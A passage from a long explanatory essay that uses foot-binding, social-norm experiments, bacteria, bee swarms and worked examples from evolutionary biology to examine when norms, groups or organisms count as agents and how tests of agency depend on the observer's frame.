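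Mackie predicted that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa. He later reported that villages in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing of his article, and that it had worked in the village of Malicounda. This is good evidence that pledges can end such a practice, but not that they ended foot-binding in rural China.

### Girls who sat and spun

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Bossen and Gates argue that foot-binding served to make young girls sit still and spin, weave or do other handwork. Many village families depended on selling what the girls made. When factories began to produce cheap thread and cloth, this work lost its value and mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet. Bossen and Gates found this pattern at all their research sites, including Tinghsien.

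Their strongest evidence against the marriage explanation comes from an earlier paper with Melissa Brown, *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with more than 7,000 elderly village women. About 99 per cent had married, although only 66 per cent of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Women whose feet were still bound at marriage did not generally marry into richer families than other women, except in parts of Sichuan. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that mothers still believed binding would help.

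This refutes the belief that an unbound girl could not marry, at least for the last generations of bound women. It is less damaging to Mackie's theory, because a false belief can keep a convention going as well as a true one. The women also grew up when many girls were already unbound, whereas in Tinghsien in the 1890s there were hardly any unbound brides to compare with bound ones.

*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) tested the labour theory on women from 12 inland provinces. After allowing for county, year of birth and family wealth, it found that girls who did handwork for sale or wages had about 1.6 times the odds of being bound. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, this result held in Sichuan but became uncertain in the other 11 provinces. In those provinces, having a bound mother raised the odds about sixfold.

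The correlation does not show that mothers bound girls' feet to make them work. Girls with bound feet may have done more handwork because they could do less in the fields. On average, the women in the survey had been bound at about five, but those who spun had learned at about eleven. They could have done simpler handwork before then, but about six years is a long time to wait for the main benefit. In a review of *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Jiao also objects that Bossen and Gates left marriage out of their statistical analysis, so they could not tell whether marriage or work was the stronger motive.

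At the start of their book, Bossen and Gates quote one woman's memory of foot-binding that includes both motives. When she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, told her that nobody would want her with big feet, made her walk home and sat her down to spin.

Taiwan provides better evidence on cause and effect. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of Taiwanese women with bound feet fell from 68 to 11 per cent between 1905 and 1920. Sugarcane, which needed more female labour than rice, was spreading at the time, and more women unbound their feet in townships that grew more of it. To check that the crop was the cause, the researchers used the routes of railways built only to carry cane. The paper also supports the marriage theory. Among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group, fewer women had ever had their feet bound where more of the neighbours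 were Hakka, whose men did not look for brides with bound feet.

The two theories are compatible if work and marriage both affect a bound daughter's value. In the example, if 2 of her 6 points came from spinning, factory thread would reduce her value to 4 and lower the tipping point to 0.4, just as the reformers' campaign might have done. The theories still make different predictions. If only work mattered, each family could stop binding as soon as spinning no longer paid, whatever its neighbours did. If marriage mattered too, two villages facing the same thread prices could behave differently because more families had already stopped in one than in the other.

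The evidence that campaigns ended binding in the villages is weak. Gates's interviewees almost never remembered hearing propaganda against it, and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who had heard of a government ban were just as likely to be bound as those who had not. Mackie replied that villagers could have copied elites without meeting a campaigner. This is plausible, since parents only needed to see unbound girls marrying well. His case is stronger for the cities, although factories arrived there around the same time as the pledge societies.

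### Following a rule that nobody likes

Women interviewed about why mothers bound their daughters' feet most often mentioned custom and popularity, while 36 per cent linked the practice to marriage. In Jiangxi and Hubei, people said that a woman with natural feet made her bed look like a grave because her feet stuck up like a tombstone. According to Mackerras's (2020) review of *Footbinding as Fashion*, John Shepherd concludes that mothers mainly wanted respect and feared ridicule.

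Ridicule made foot-binding more than a convention. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says that a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it too. They must also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Drivers choosing a side of the road need only consider what other drivers will do, but a mother deciding whether to bind her daughter's feet also worried about what the neighbours would think of her.

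Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist without anyone approving of it. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60 per cent of the women wanted to abolish female genital cutting, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. Even if these women had known exactly what the others thought, they could still have been stuck with the practice, because a daughter's prospects depended on what other families would do.

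People can also keep following a norm because they misjudge what others think of it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. The students rated their own comfort at about 5 on an 11-point scale and the average student's at about 7. Each saw the others drink without complaint and took this for approval, despite knowing that their own silence didn't mean they approved. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's did not.

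Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy (2005) modelled a more extreme case, which they named the emperor's dilemma after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes". In the model, a few people sincerely support a norm and most oppose it. Each person decides whether to comply and whether to pressure others, depending on the pressure they see around them. Opponents who comply may also enforce the norm to avoid looking insincere, which pushes their neighbours to comply. When everyone could see everyone else, there were too few believers to start the spread. When people saw only their immediate neighbours, believers could dominate one area and the norm could spread from there. Extra ties between distant people sometimes stopped it, because they exposed people to others who were not complying.

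Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested for such false enforcement in three experiments. In the first, participants who had gone along with a group's mistaken judgment of some wines then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. Participants in the second did the same after going along with a group's praise for a worthless academic text. In the third, criticising a dissenter made people seem more sincere to observers.

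A woman who mocked a neighbour's unbound daughter might have been doing the same thing. Nobody measured what mothers privately thought of binding while it was common, or what they believed other mothers thought. Of 3,302 bound women in Sichuan, 44 per cent said they had resisted and only 20 per cent said they had agreed, but they were describing how they had felt as children.

The difference matters to reformers because publishing an honest survey could be enough to end a norm if people have only misread one another. When people already know that everyone dislikes the norm but would be worse off if they stopped alone, they need a way to stop together. The pledge societies helped with both problems, because a public promise revealed what a family thought and committed it to act.

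### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) measured a tipping point directly. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people and repeatedly paired members to name a face in a photograph. Pairs earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. The new name took over when confederates made up at least about 25 per cent of the group, but not when they made up less.

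A simple calculation shows why a small increase can matter so much. Suppose people use whichever name they have met more often in their last 12 encounters. If 15 per cent of the group are confederates, the chance of meeting the new name at least seven times in 12 is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

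The 25 per cent figure does not apply to foot-binding, because the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and a mismatch cost them very little. The researchers expected the threshold to vary with the setting, for instance with how many past encounters people take into account.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) ran the same kind of game with populations of language models from 2023 and 2024. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds, but the populations still converged on a name, usually a single letter. Some populations settled on one letter far more often than expected by chance, even though the individual models had shown no bias toward it before play began. The bias came from how the models responded to earlier matches and mismatches. Committed minorities could overturn these conventions too, but the size they needed varied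 widely between models.

An observer could describe such a population as preferring a letter that none of its members prefers. The members' tendencies explain the result, but testing one model with no history of play does not reveal them.

### Is a norm an agent?

Foot-binding passes part of the test for goal-directedness. It persisted through bans and wars, and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report that many women took off their bindings to avoid a fine or escape an army, then put them back on when the danger had passed. In the worked example, a population that moves from *q* = 0 to *q* = 0.3 will return to 0. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, so the return alone doesn't show that the norm has a goal. The example explains it using only families who want good marriages for their daughters.

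Some writers would say the norm itself had something like an interest. In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, ideas and fashions are "memes", which spread by imitation as genes spread by reproduction, whether or not they benefit the people who carry them. Dennett developed the idea further, and in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) he compares some ideas to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so let the fluke continue its life cycle. On this view, foot-binding could last for a thousand years because people kept copying it despite the harm, much as the *t* haplotype spreads while harming mice. Several features of the practice seem to fit. Mothers did it to children too young to refuse, severe binding was irreversible, and bound mothers were far more likely to have bound daughters.

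Mackie follows Thomas Schelling and David Lewis in treating norms as equilibria, states in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. This explains why foot-binding persisted without assuming that the norm has interests. Mothers with bound feet may have bound their daughters' feet because they lived in the same marriage market as their own mothers had. Daniel Nettle's *The cultural and the agentic* supports this approach, arguing that people copy norms faithfully only while the norms suit them reasonably well. Nettle also grants that people often obey norms when nobody is watching, which a calculation of rewards and punishments does not fully explain.

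The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects to memes on different grounds. In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), he imagines a chain of people who each glance at the previous person's drawing and then reproduce it. Errors build up if the original is a meaningless scribble, but if it is a five-pointed star, the last drawing may be as good as the first, because each person recognises a star and draws one from their own knowledge, correcting any slips. Much of the information that makes the stars similar therefore comes from the people drawing them, not from the first star. Sperber thinks most culture spreads this way, with people rebuilding ideas from hints and from what they already know.

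Foot-binding seems to have involved both copying and reconstruction. The technique appears to have been copied, since it took skill and some women said they had never been bound, or had been bound badly, because their mother had died or remarried. But no one had to teach a mother the rule that girls should be bound, because she could work it out from which girls got married. If parents reconstructed the rule this way, it could change within a few years once they saw unbound girls marrying.

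In *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, Stotts (2026) holds that a cook who flicks her wrist the way her father did is copying him, even if she never realises it. Stotts is writing about organisations and leaves norms aside, but by the same standard, most foot-binding would count as copying. Selection also requires differences between versions of a practice to last long enough for the more successful versions to spread. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd (2002) showed that this can happen even if people reconstruct ideas inaccurately. If everyone's errors lead them towards one of a few stable versions, those versions can compete much as genes do.

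### Shaped to last, or only stuck?

A norm that selection had shaped to resist change would be a better candidate for an as-if agent than one that people were merely stuck with. A norm's age does not show which kind it is, because people have mostly dropped the customs that were easy to drop. The remaining ones tend to be hard to drop, just as the charities that remain after sorting tend to be those that resist change.

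To test whether selection favoured versions of the norm that were hard to abandon, researchers would need to compare districts. In some districts, binding broke the arch of the foot, while in others families used a milder form, sometimes called "cucumber" feet, which a woman could later undo. If selection did favour the irreversible form, binding should have lasted longer in the districts that used it, and the form should have spread to neighbouring districts *because* it lasted longer. This would be the kind of feedback loop that Elster demanded. Researchers would also have to rule out Mackie's simpler explanation for the severe form, that families competed for status by making their daughters' feet smaller.

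If people were merely stuck, the history of the different versions should not matter. Two districts with the same marriage prospects, income from handwork and expectations should stop binding at the same point, even if one had a much older or more severe tradition. Binding should end if reformers changed those conditions, and it might return if they could restore the old ones.

The sudden end of foot-binding fits the second account more easily, but it does not rule out selection, because organisms also fail when they meet a danger their ancestors never faced. Foot-binding had survived official bans since the seventeenth century, but pledge societies and factory thread were new.

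## Testing which cases are agents, and at which level

Someone could treat foot-binding as an agent by saying that its goal was to last for centuries and then disappear. No evidence could count against this claim, because the goal only restates what happened. One could likewise assign a rock the goal of reaching the bottom if it rolls downhill, or of staying put if it doesn't. A broad definition of agency needs a way to exclude such trivial goals, which fit a thing's behaviour only because an observer chose them to fit.

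The problem also arises mathematically when researchers infer goals from behaviour. They often look for a way of scoring outcomes, called a reward function, that the behaviour would maximise. Abel and colleagues point out that a function that scores every outcome as zero always works, because no action could earn more. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give two other examples in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A stone in a maze does as well as it can at reaching some cheese, because it cannot move. A mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns seems perfectly successful at collecting black holes.

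Observers also have to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might be after that piece, any cheese or anything edible. An experimenter could swap the cheddar for bread to narrow this down, but there would always be another condition to test. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

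### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that all four conditions of agency (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adjusting in light of that goal) depend on a frame, meaning a set of choices an observer makes beforehand. They illustrate the boundary condition with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.

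When researchers use a causal model to find the source of an action, the answer depends on which variables they include. This is so even though the source can seem definite, since a bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. As for goals, a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Ruling out that goal requires a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help to explain something. Similarly, a program with a fixed response to each input changes its output whenever the input changes but never changes the responses themselves, so an observer has to decide which kind of change counts as adjustment.

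In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) gives another reason for distrust by describing simulated creatures that evolved to behave as if they had goals, although some did not even qualify as causal units separate from their environment.

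Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only a Class III system can be an agent, though belonging to that class is not enough.

This classification still requires a frame. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. Perhaps the difference is that many thermostats switch on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, so what they do at 20 depends on whether they are already on. Such a thermostat counts as having a memory only if the description includes this gap. *E. coli* is no easier to classify, because its methyl groups could be a memory that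 a fixed rule uses or a change in the rule by which its receptors respond.

Other critics worry about what the observer's choice leaves out. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep to a stable state. If finding such a state were enough for agency, we could not distinguish a cell, which produces its own norms, from a thermostat, whose norms come from its user. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if an outside agent has to draw a system's boundary, another agent has to draw that agent's boundary, and so on in an infinite regress.

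*E. coli* has a membrane whether or not a biologist is looking, and the observer only chooses which boundary to study, so the regress isn't serious. Something can also depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat. But physicists can convert one speed into the other exactly, while Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting between frames. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive power might be a guide. Until someone finds a better guide, a claim that something is an agent should at least specify the thing, its environment and the period.

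### Moving the thing somewhere else

Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to identify candidates for having goals. They imagine isolating a thing and putting it at a random place in its normal environment, meaning the conditions and other things it usually interacts with. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it needs an exact position in some larger system, any goal belongs to that system.

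| Thing | Environment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene | Nucleus | Fails | It lacks the DNA sequence where copying starts |
| Human chromosome | Nucleus | Passes in a limited sense | It has its own starting points for copying |
| Human chromosome | Rest of the cell | Fails | The copying machinery is in the nucleus |
| Autonomous retrotransposon | Cell | Passes | It encodes the enzymes that copy it and insert the copy |
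| Other retrotransposons | Cell | Depends | They need enzymes from autonomous ones |
| Cell | Body, or water for single-celled organisms | Usually passes | It needs resources but no exact position |
| Organ | Body | Usually fails | Surgeons have to reconnect it to blood vessels and nerves |
| Insect colony | Habitat | Usually passes | It can go on growing and dividing |

Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that spread through a genome via RNA copies, which enzymes turn back into DNA at new positions. Like the *t* haplotype, they can spread at their host's expense. But a cell copies *t* only when it copies the whole chromosome, so *t* should fail a test of agency that an autonomous retrotransposon passes.

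Explanations that mention goals can still be useful for things that fail the test. A heart fails it, but saying that the heart is for pumping blood is often more useful than a book-length account of fluids, muscles and nerves. Bourrat and Barron defend the gene's-eye view in the same way. Passing the test doesn't prove much, because Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether a candidate really represents a goal.

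They also admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary. They compare it to a problem in probability, where a woman's chance of dying this year depends on whether an insurer groups her with other 60-year-olds or with other smokers. The choice matters for organoids, small organ-like structures that scientists grow from stem cells. Organoids survive outside the body, which seems to contradict the conclusion about organs. But if the environment is the laboratory, an organoid placed at a random spot in it will die.

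### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider one. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

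Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. These figures swap if the experimenters reverse either pair of probabilities, so that the cheese is usually on the left or the mouse usually slips the wrong way. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches to choosing left is adapting to the consequences of its choice.

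Further changes show what the mouse wants. The experimenters can hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any, while a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting. The experimenters can also prevent the mouse's choice from having any effect. If the mouse still changes its choice whenever they move the cheese, it is not choosing for the sake of the choice's effects.

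This test excludes the rock's trivial goals because it depends on what would happen in new circumstances, which a goal invented to fit past behaviour doesn't predict. But the result also depends on the variables researchers include. If they recorded the mouse's position and left out the cheese, they would conclude that the mouse wanted to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method identifies agents only relative to a choice of variables.

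### How long selection takes to adapt

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. The thermostat therefore fails the causal test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues think many simple agents likewise get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

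Natural selection can replace the designers, but it takes time. Suppose that 99 cacti in 100 have spines, and that spines begin to attract goats, so spiny plants leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than spineless ones. The ratio of spiny to spineless plants will fall by 5 per cent each generation, although no individual cactus will lose its spines, and spineless plants will become the majority after 90 generations. Ninety generations take 30 hours for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, but centuries for slow-growing cacti. If no spineless plants were left, the population could not start to adapt until a mutation produced one.

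Selection therefore passes the test only over a period long enough for variants to arise and spread. A copy of *t* never adjusts to its circumstances. Where females mate with several males, existing copies just become rarer. Over many generations, selection could still favour a version of *t* that suits those conditions, and the link between *t* and emigration may be an example.

Selection is slow, but it can correct errors that a faster learner cannot. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models an agent that searches and learns with the wrong target. The agent steadily improves by its own standard but remains short of what would be best. The population can still recover, because selection depends on actual reproduction and not on the agent's standard.

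*E. coli* makes a similar error when it follows MeAsp, which it cannot digest. The cell will not learn to ignore MeAsp, but if following it made cells miss enough food, strains that ignored it should spread. However, a single cell does stop responding to oxygen within its own lifetime if it can no longer use the gas.

### Replacing a group with one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) say in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group of agents counts as one agent when a model with a single agent correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone intervenes. The test needs a detailed model of the members, a simpler model with one agent, and a translation between the two. Changing something in the detailed model, such as what the members want, should lead to the same predicted group behavior as making the translated change in the simple model.

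Trivial goals are a problem here too, because any group fits the model of an agent that is indifferent to everything. That model is never wrong, since it predicts nothing in particular. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of acting differs between at least two situations.

The first example is actor-critic learning, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring and aims only to be accurate. The other part, the actor, takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself.

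Suppose the program can go through door A or door B. Door A leads to the red room 20 per cent of the time and door B leads there 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both lead to the blue room. The red room contains a reward 90 per cent of the time and the blue room 10 per cent. An accurate critic will rate A at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and B at 0.66, so the actor will choose B. If someone swaps the two rooms' reward probabilities, the ratings become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor will switch to A. A model with one agent that wants the reward, and no separate critic, makes the same predictions.

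Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents in this program. They suggested that describing it as one agent was also accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this description gives the right result for every change to the rooms or the rewards. It also prevents a mistake that can arise from treating the actor and the critic as separate agents. A standard way of working out what an agent has reason to influence suggests that neither has reason to influence which room the program enters, although the program as a whole clearly heads for the better one.

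### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much their country will pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her own country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. She therefore benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from the world total.

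In the simple model, each country is one agent with a formula of the same form, using *A*, *B* and *D*. Its best choice is then

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Suppose that *A*/*B* is 10 and *D*/*B* is 0.2 in all five countries. Each will pollute 2.5 units, for a total of 12.5. If a tax lowers *A*/*B* to 8 in one country, that country will cut its pollution to 1.6 units, and each of the others will raise its own to 2.6, because the total has fallen.

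The simulated interventions made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to predict the resulting changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. They compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed the interventions would have no effect.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with one agent per country | Change in error |
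|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total satisfaction. The sum of the citizens' formulas has the same form as each individual formula, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation. The median result is more informative because a country where the middle vote wins was not guaranteed to behave like one agent.

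Under the third rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. Neither model can predict who will be drawn, so even the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. Each citizen drawn may choose sensibly, but the country has no stable preferences that would help predict its next choice.

### The seven cases

Bourrat and Barron's article covers single-celled organisms, multicellular organisms and insect colonies, and the table marks the verdicts on these as published. The other verdicts apply the three tests to cases that their authors did not discuss. These verdicts rest on the evidence about each case and are more open to dispute.

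| Case | Relocation | Changed consequences | One-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype | Fails: the cell copies it only as part of a chromosome | Fails in one mouse, but versions of *t* could adapt over generations | Fails for the mouse's genome as a whole, because damaging his sperm does not help the male |
| *E. coli* | Passes (published): it can live wherever there is food | Partly: it adjusts in seconds to where an attractant is, but usually takes generations to adjust to whether it is food | Passes in most gradients: the goal of reaching more attractant predicts where the cell goes |
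| Flatworm | Passes (published): even a cut trunk can become a whole worm | Regrowth probably fails: two-headed worms regrow both heads every time | Passes for ordinary cuts, but fails after octanol, when normal-looking worms regrow one head or two at random |
| Honeybee swarm | Passes (published): beekeepers move whole colonies | Passes within hours for features that scouts can inspect | Passes when one site is clearly the best |
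| Court | Fails: its rulings would have no force in another country | Passes: judges can change a rule when they see its effects | Passes if judges reason from the court's findings, but fails if they vote afresh on each verdict |
| Polio charity | Partly: it could raise money elsewhere, but it does not reproduce | Passes within years: its leaders narrowed the programme when donations fell | Probably passes, if its goals include keeping its donors |
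| Foot-binding | Fails unless enough families move together | Fails: the parents adapt, and the norm changes only because they do | Fails: every family may bind although all would be better off if none did |

### Why the verdicts conflict

The court and the bacterium differ most clearly on the first two tests. Like a kidney, a court fails the relocation test because its powers depend on its place in a larger system, in this case a legal one. Yet it can respond to consequences that no judge has met before, which *E. coli* mostly cannot do. The relocation test checks whether a thing is independent enough to have goals of its own, while changing the consequences tests how flexibly it pursues them. Bourrat and Barron designed their test for living things, so its demand for reproduction may be unfair to institutions. Without that requirement, the charity would pass, but the court would still fail.

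The causal test and the collective test can also give different results for agents that want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly merges agents with a shared goal. If a robot helps a woman get what she wants, for example, the method counts them as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show why a shared goal is not enough to make two agents one. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, but only 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both.

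Foot-binding has a similar structure, because no family could gain by stopping while the others continued. The pair described by Jørgensen and colleagues do behave like one agent if each chooses assuming that the other will respond sensibly. Pledge societies gave families some reason to expect that others would follow if they stopped. A congregation that pledged together could therefore pass the collective test even if the surrounding province failed it.

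Whether the swarm passes depends on how a modeller frames the experiment. In Seeley and Buhrman's test with a widened entrance, the swarm abandoned the large nest box for the small one. If the modeller treats the scouts' visits as a way of learning what each choice would lead to, like the mouse's repeated trials, then the swarm adapted to changed consequences and passes. But if the modeller treats the size of the entrance as information the swarm already had when it decided, then only the information changed, and the swarm followed the same rule as before, as a thermostat does when the weather turns cold.

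Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a whole cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts would ever change their rules, provided that the simple model keeps all the information on which the whole acts. On the second description, this result would rule out the swarm as a non-trivial agent, because each scout keeps judging entrances the same way. Both descriptions predict that the swarm will abandon the widened box. Their predictions would differ if large entrances became safer than small ones, because only a swarm that could revise its scouts' preferences would then choose differently. That revision would probably take many generations of bees.

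## How the same facts can show different agents at different levels

Whether a honeybee swarm passes a test of agency can depend on how a modeller describes the experiment. Similarly, two people who describe a population at different levels can agree about every birth and death in it and still disagree about which agents are involved. Evolutionary biologists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly over whether natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals.

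### Helpers who lose in every group and gain overall

Suppose that 20 animals live in two groups of ten. Group A has eight helpers and two non-helpers, and group B has two helpers and eight non-helpers. Each animal has 4 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of its group that helps, but helping reduces an animal's own total by 1. The animals reproduce without mating, and offspring are the same type as their parent.

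| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per helper | 7 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 8 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Total offspring | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Helpers after | 77.8% | 16.7% | 53.3% |

The share of helpers falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because group A, where most of them live, produces 60 per cent of the next generation.

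A biologist could see three kinds of agent in these figures. If the animals are agents that aim to have offspring, helping is a mistake, because a helper in group A would have 7.5 offspring instead of 7 if it stopped. If the groups are agents, helping is a good strategy, because the members of A have 7.2 offspring on average and those of B only 4.8. If the gene for helping is the agent, helping is also a good strategy, because each copy of the gene leaves 6.4 copies on average, while each copy of its alternative leaves 5.6.

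### Splitting the change between levels

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation for evolutionary change, and in 1972 he extended it to groups. When offspring are exactly like their parents, it reads

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average over groups of Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is 1 for a helper and 0 for a non-helper, *w* is an animal's number of offspring, and *Z* and *W* are the group averages of *z* and *w*. The left side is mean fitness times the change in the share of helpers. Cov(*W*, *Z*) is the part due to differences between groups, and the remaining term is the part due to differences within groups.

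Group A's share of helpers is 0.3 above the overall average, and its members have 1.2 more offspring than average. Group B is below average by the same amounts, so the between-group part is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each group, helpers have 1 fewer offspring than the others, and the variance of *z* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group part is −0.16. The two parts add up to 0.20. Dividing that by the mean fitness of 6 gives 0.033, which is the rise in the share of helpers from 50 to 53.3 per cent.

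The equation follows from the definitions of averages and covariance, so it is true of any such set of births. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He thinks the equation is valuable for defining selection, not for predicting what it will do.

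However, the equation cannot show which groups are real, so the figure of 0.36 doesn't show that the groups did anything. If we ignored where the animals live and treated the ten helpers as one group and the ten non-helpers as another, the between-group part would be 0.20 and the within-group part zero. If each new group instead contained half of group A and half of group B, these values would be swapped. Bourrat points out in *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* that one could even apply the equation to half-organisms.

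### The same change as kin selection

Kin selection explains helping by its benefits to relatives, who often carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of offspring the help adds, *c* is the number the helper loses by helping, and *r* is relatedness. In the rule's general form, *r* measures how much more a helper associates with helpers than a non-helper does, whether or not they are family. In the example, helpers live in groups that are on average 68 per cent helpers (counting themselves), and non-helpers in groups that are 32 per cent helpers, so *r* is 0.36. Helpers therefore gain 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 more offspring than non-helpers from the help given in their groups, and lose 1 by helping. Multiplying the difference of 0.8 by the variance of *z* in the whole population (0.25) gives 0.20 again.

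The two descriptions are easy to convert into each other. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rearranges Hamilton's rule into a between-group term, (*b* − *c*)*r*, and a within-group term, −*c*(1 − *r*). In the example, these terms are 1.44 and −0.64, and multiplying them by 0.25 gives Price's 0.36 and −0.16.

*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that both approaches depend on helpers associating with other helpers. If groups of ten formed at random from a large population that was half helpers, *r* would average only 0.1, because a helper's group would on average contain just one more helper than a non-helper's, namely herself. That difference would give her 0.5 more offspring, less than the 1 she gives up by helping, so helping would decline. In Price's terms, the between-group part would shrink to 0.10 and the within-group part would be −0.225.

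Gardner concludes that the long dispute between supporters of kin selection and group selection was "largely over nothing".

### Three ways to divide 0.20

Contextual analysis, a method that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, divides the same total differently. It estimates the effect of an animal's own behaviour on its number of offspring with the group's make-up held fixed, and the effect of the group's make-up with the animal's behaviour held fixed. In the example these effects are −1 and 5. A variant called the neighbour approach leaves each animal out when measuring its group's make-up. A helper gets back 0.5 offspring from her own help, so on this approach her net loss is 0.5.

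| Method | Group part | Individual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Contextual analysis | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour approach | 0.325 | −0.125 | 0.20 |

Hamilton's rule also gives 0.45 for the benefit of a helper's company (1.8 × 0.25). Biologists who use contextual analysis call this number group selection, while those who use Hamilton's rule call it kin selection.

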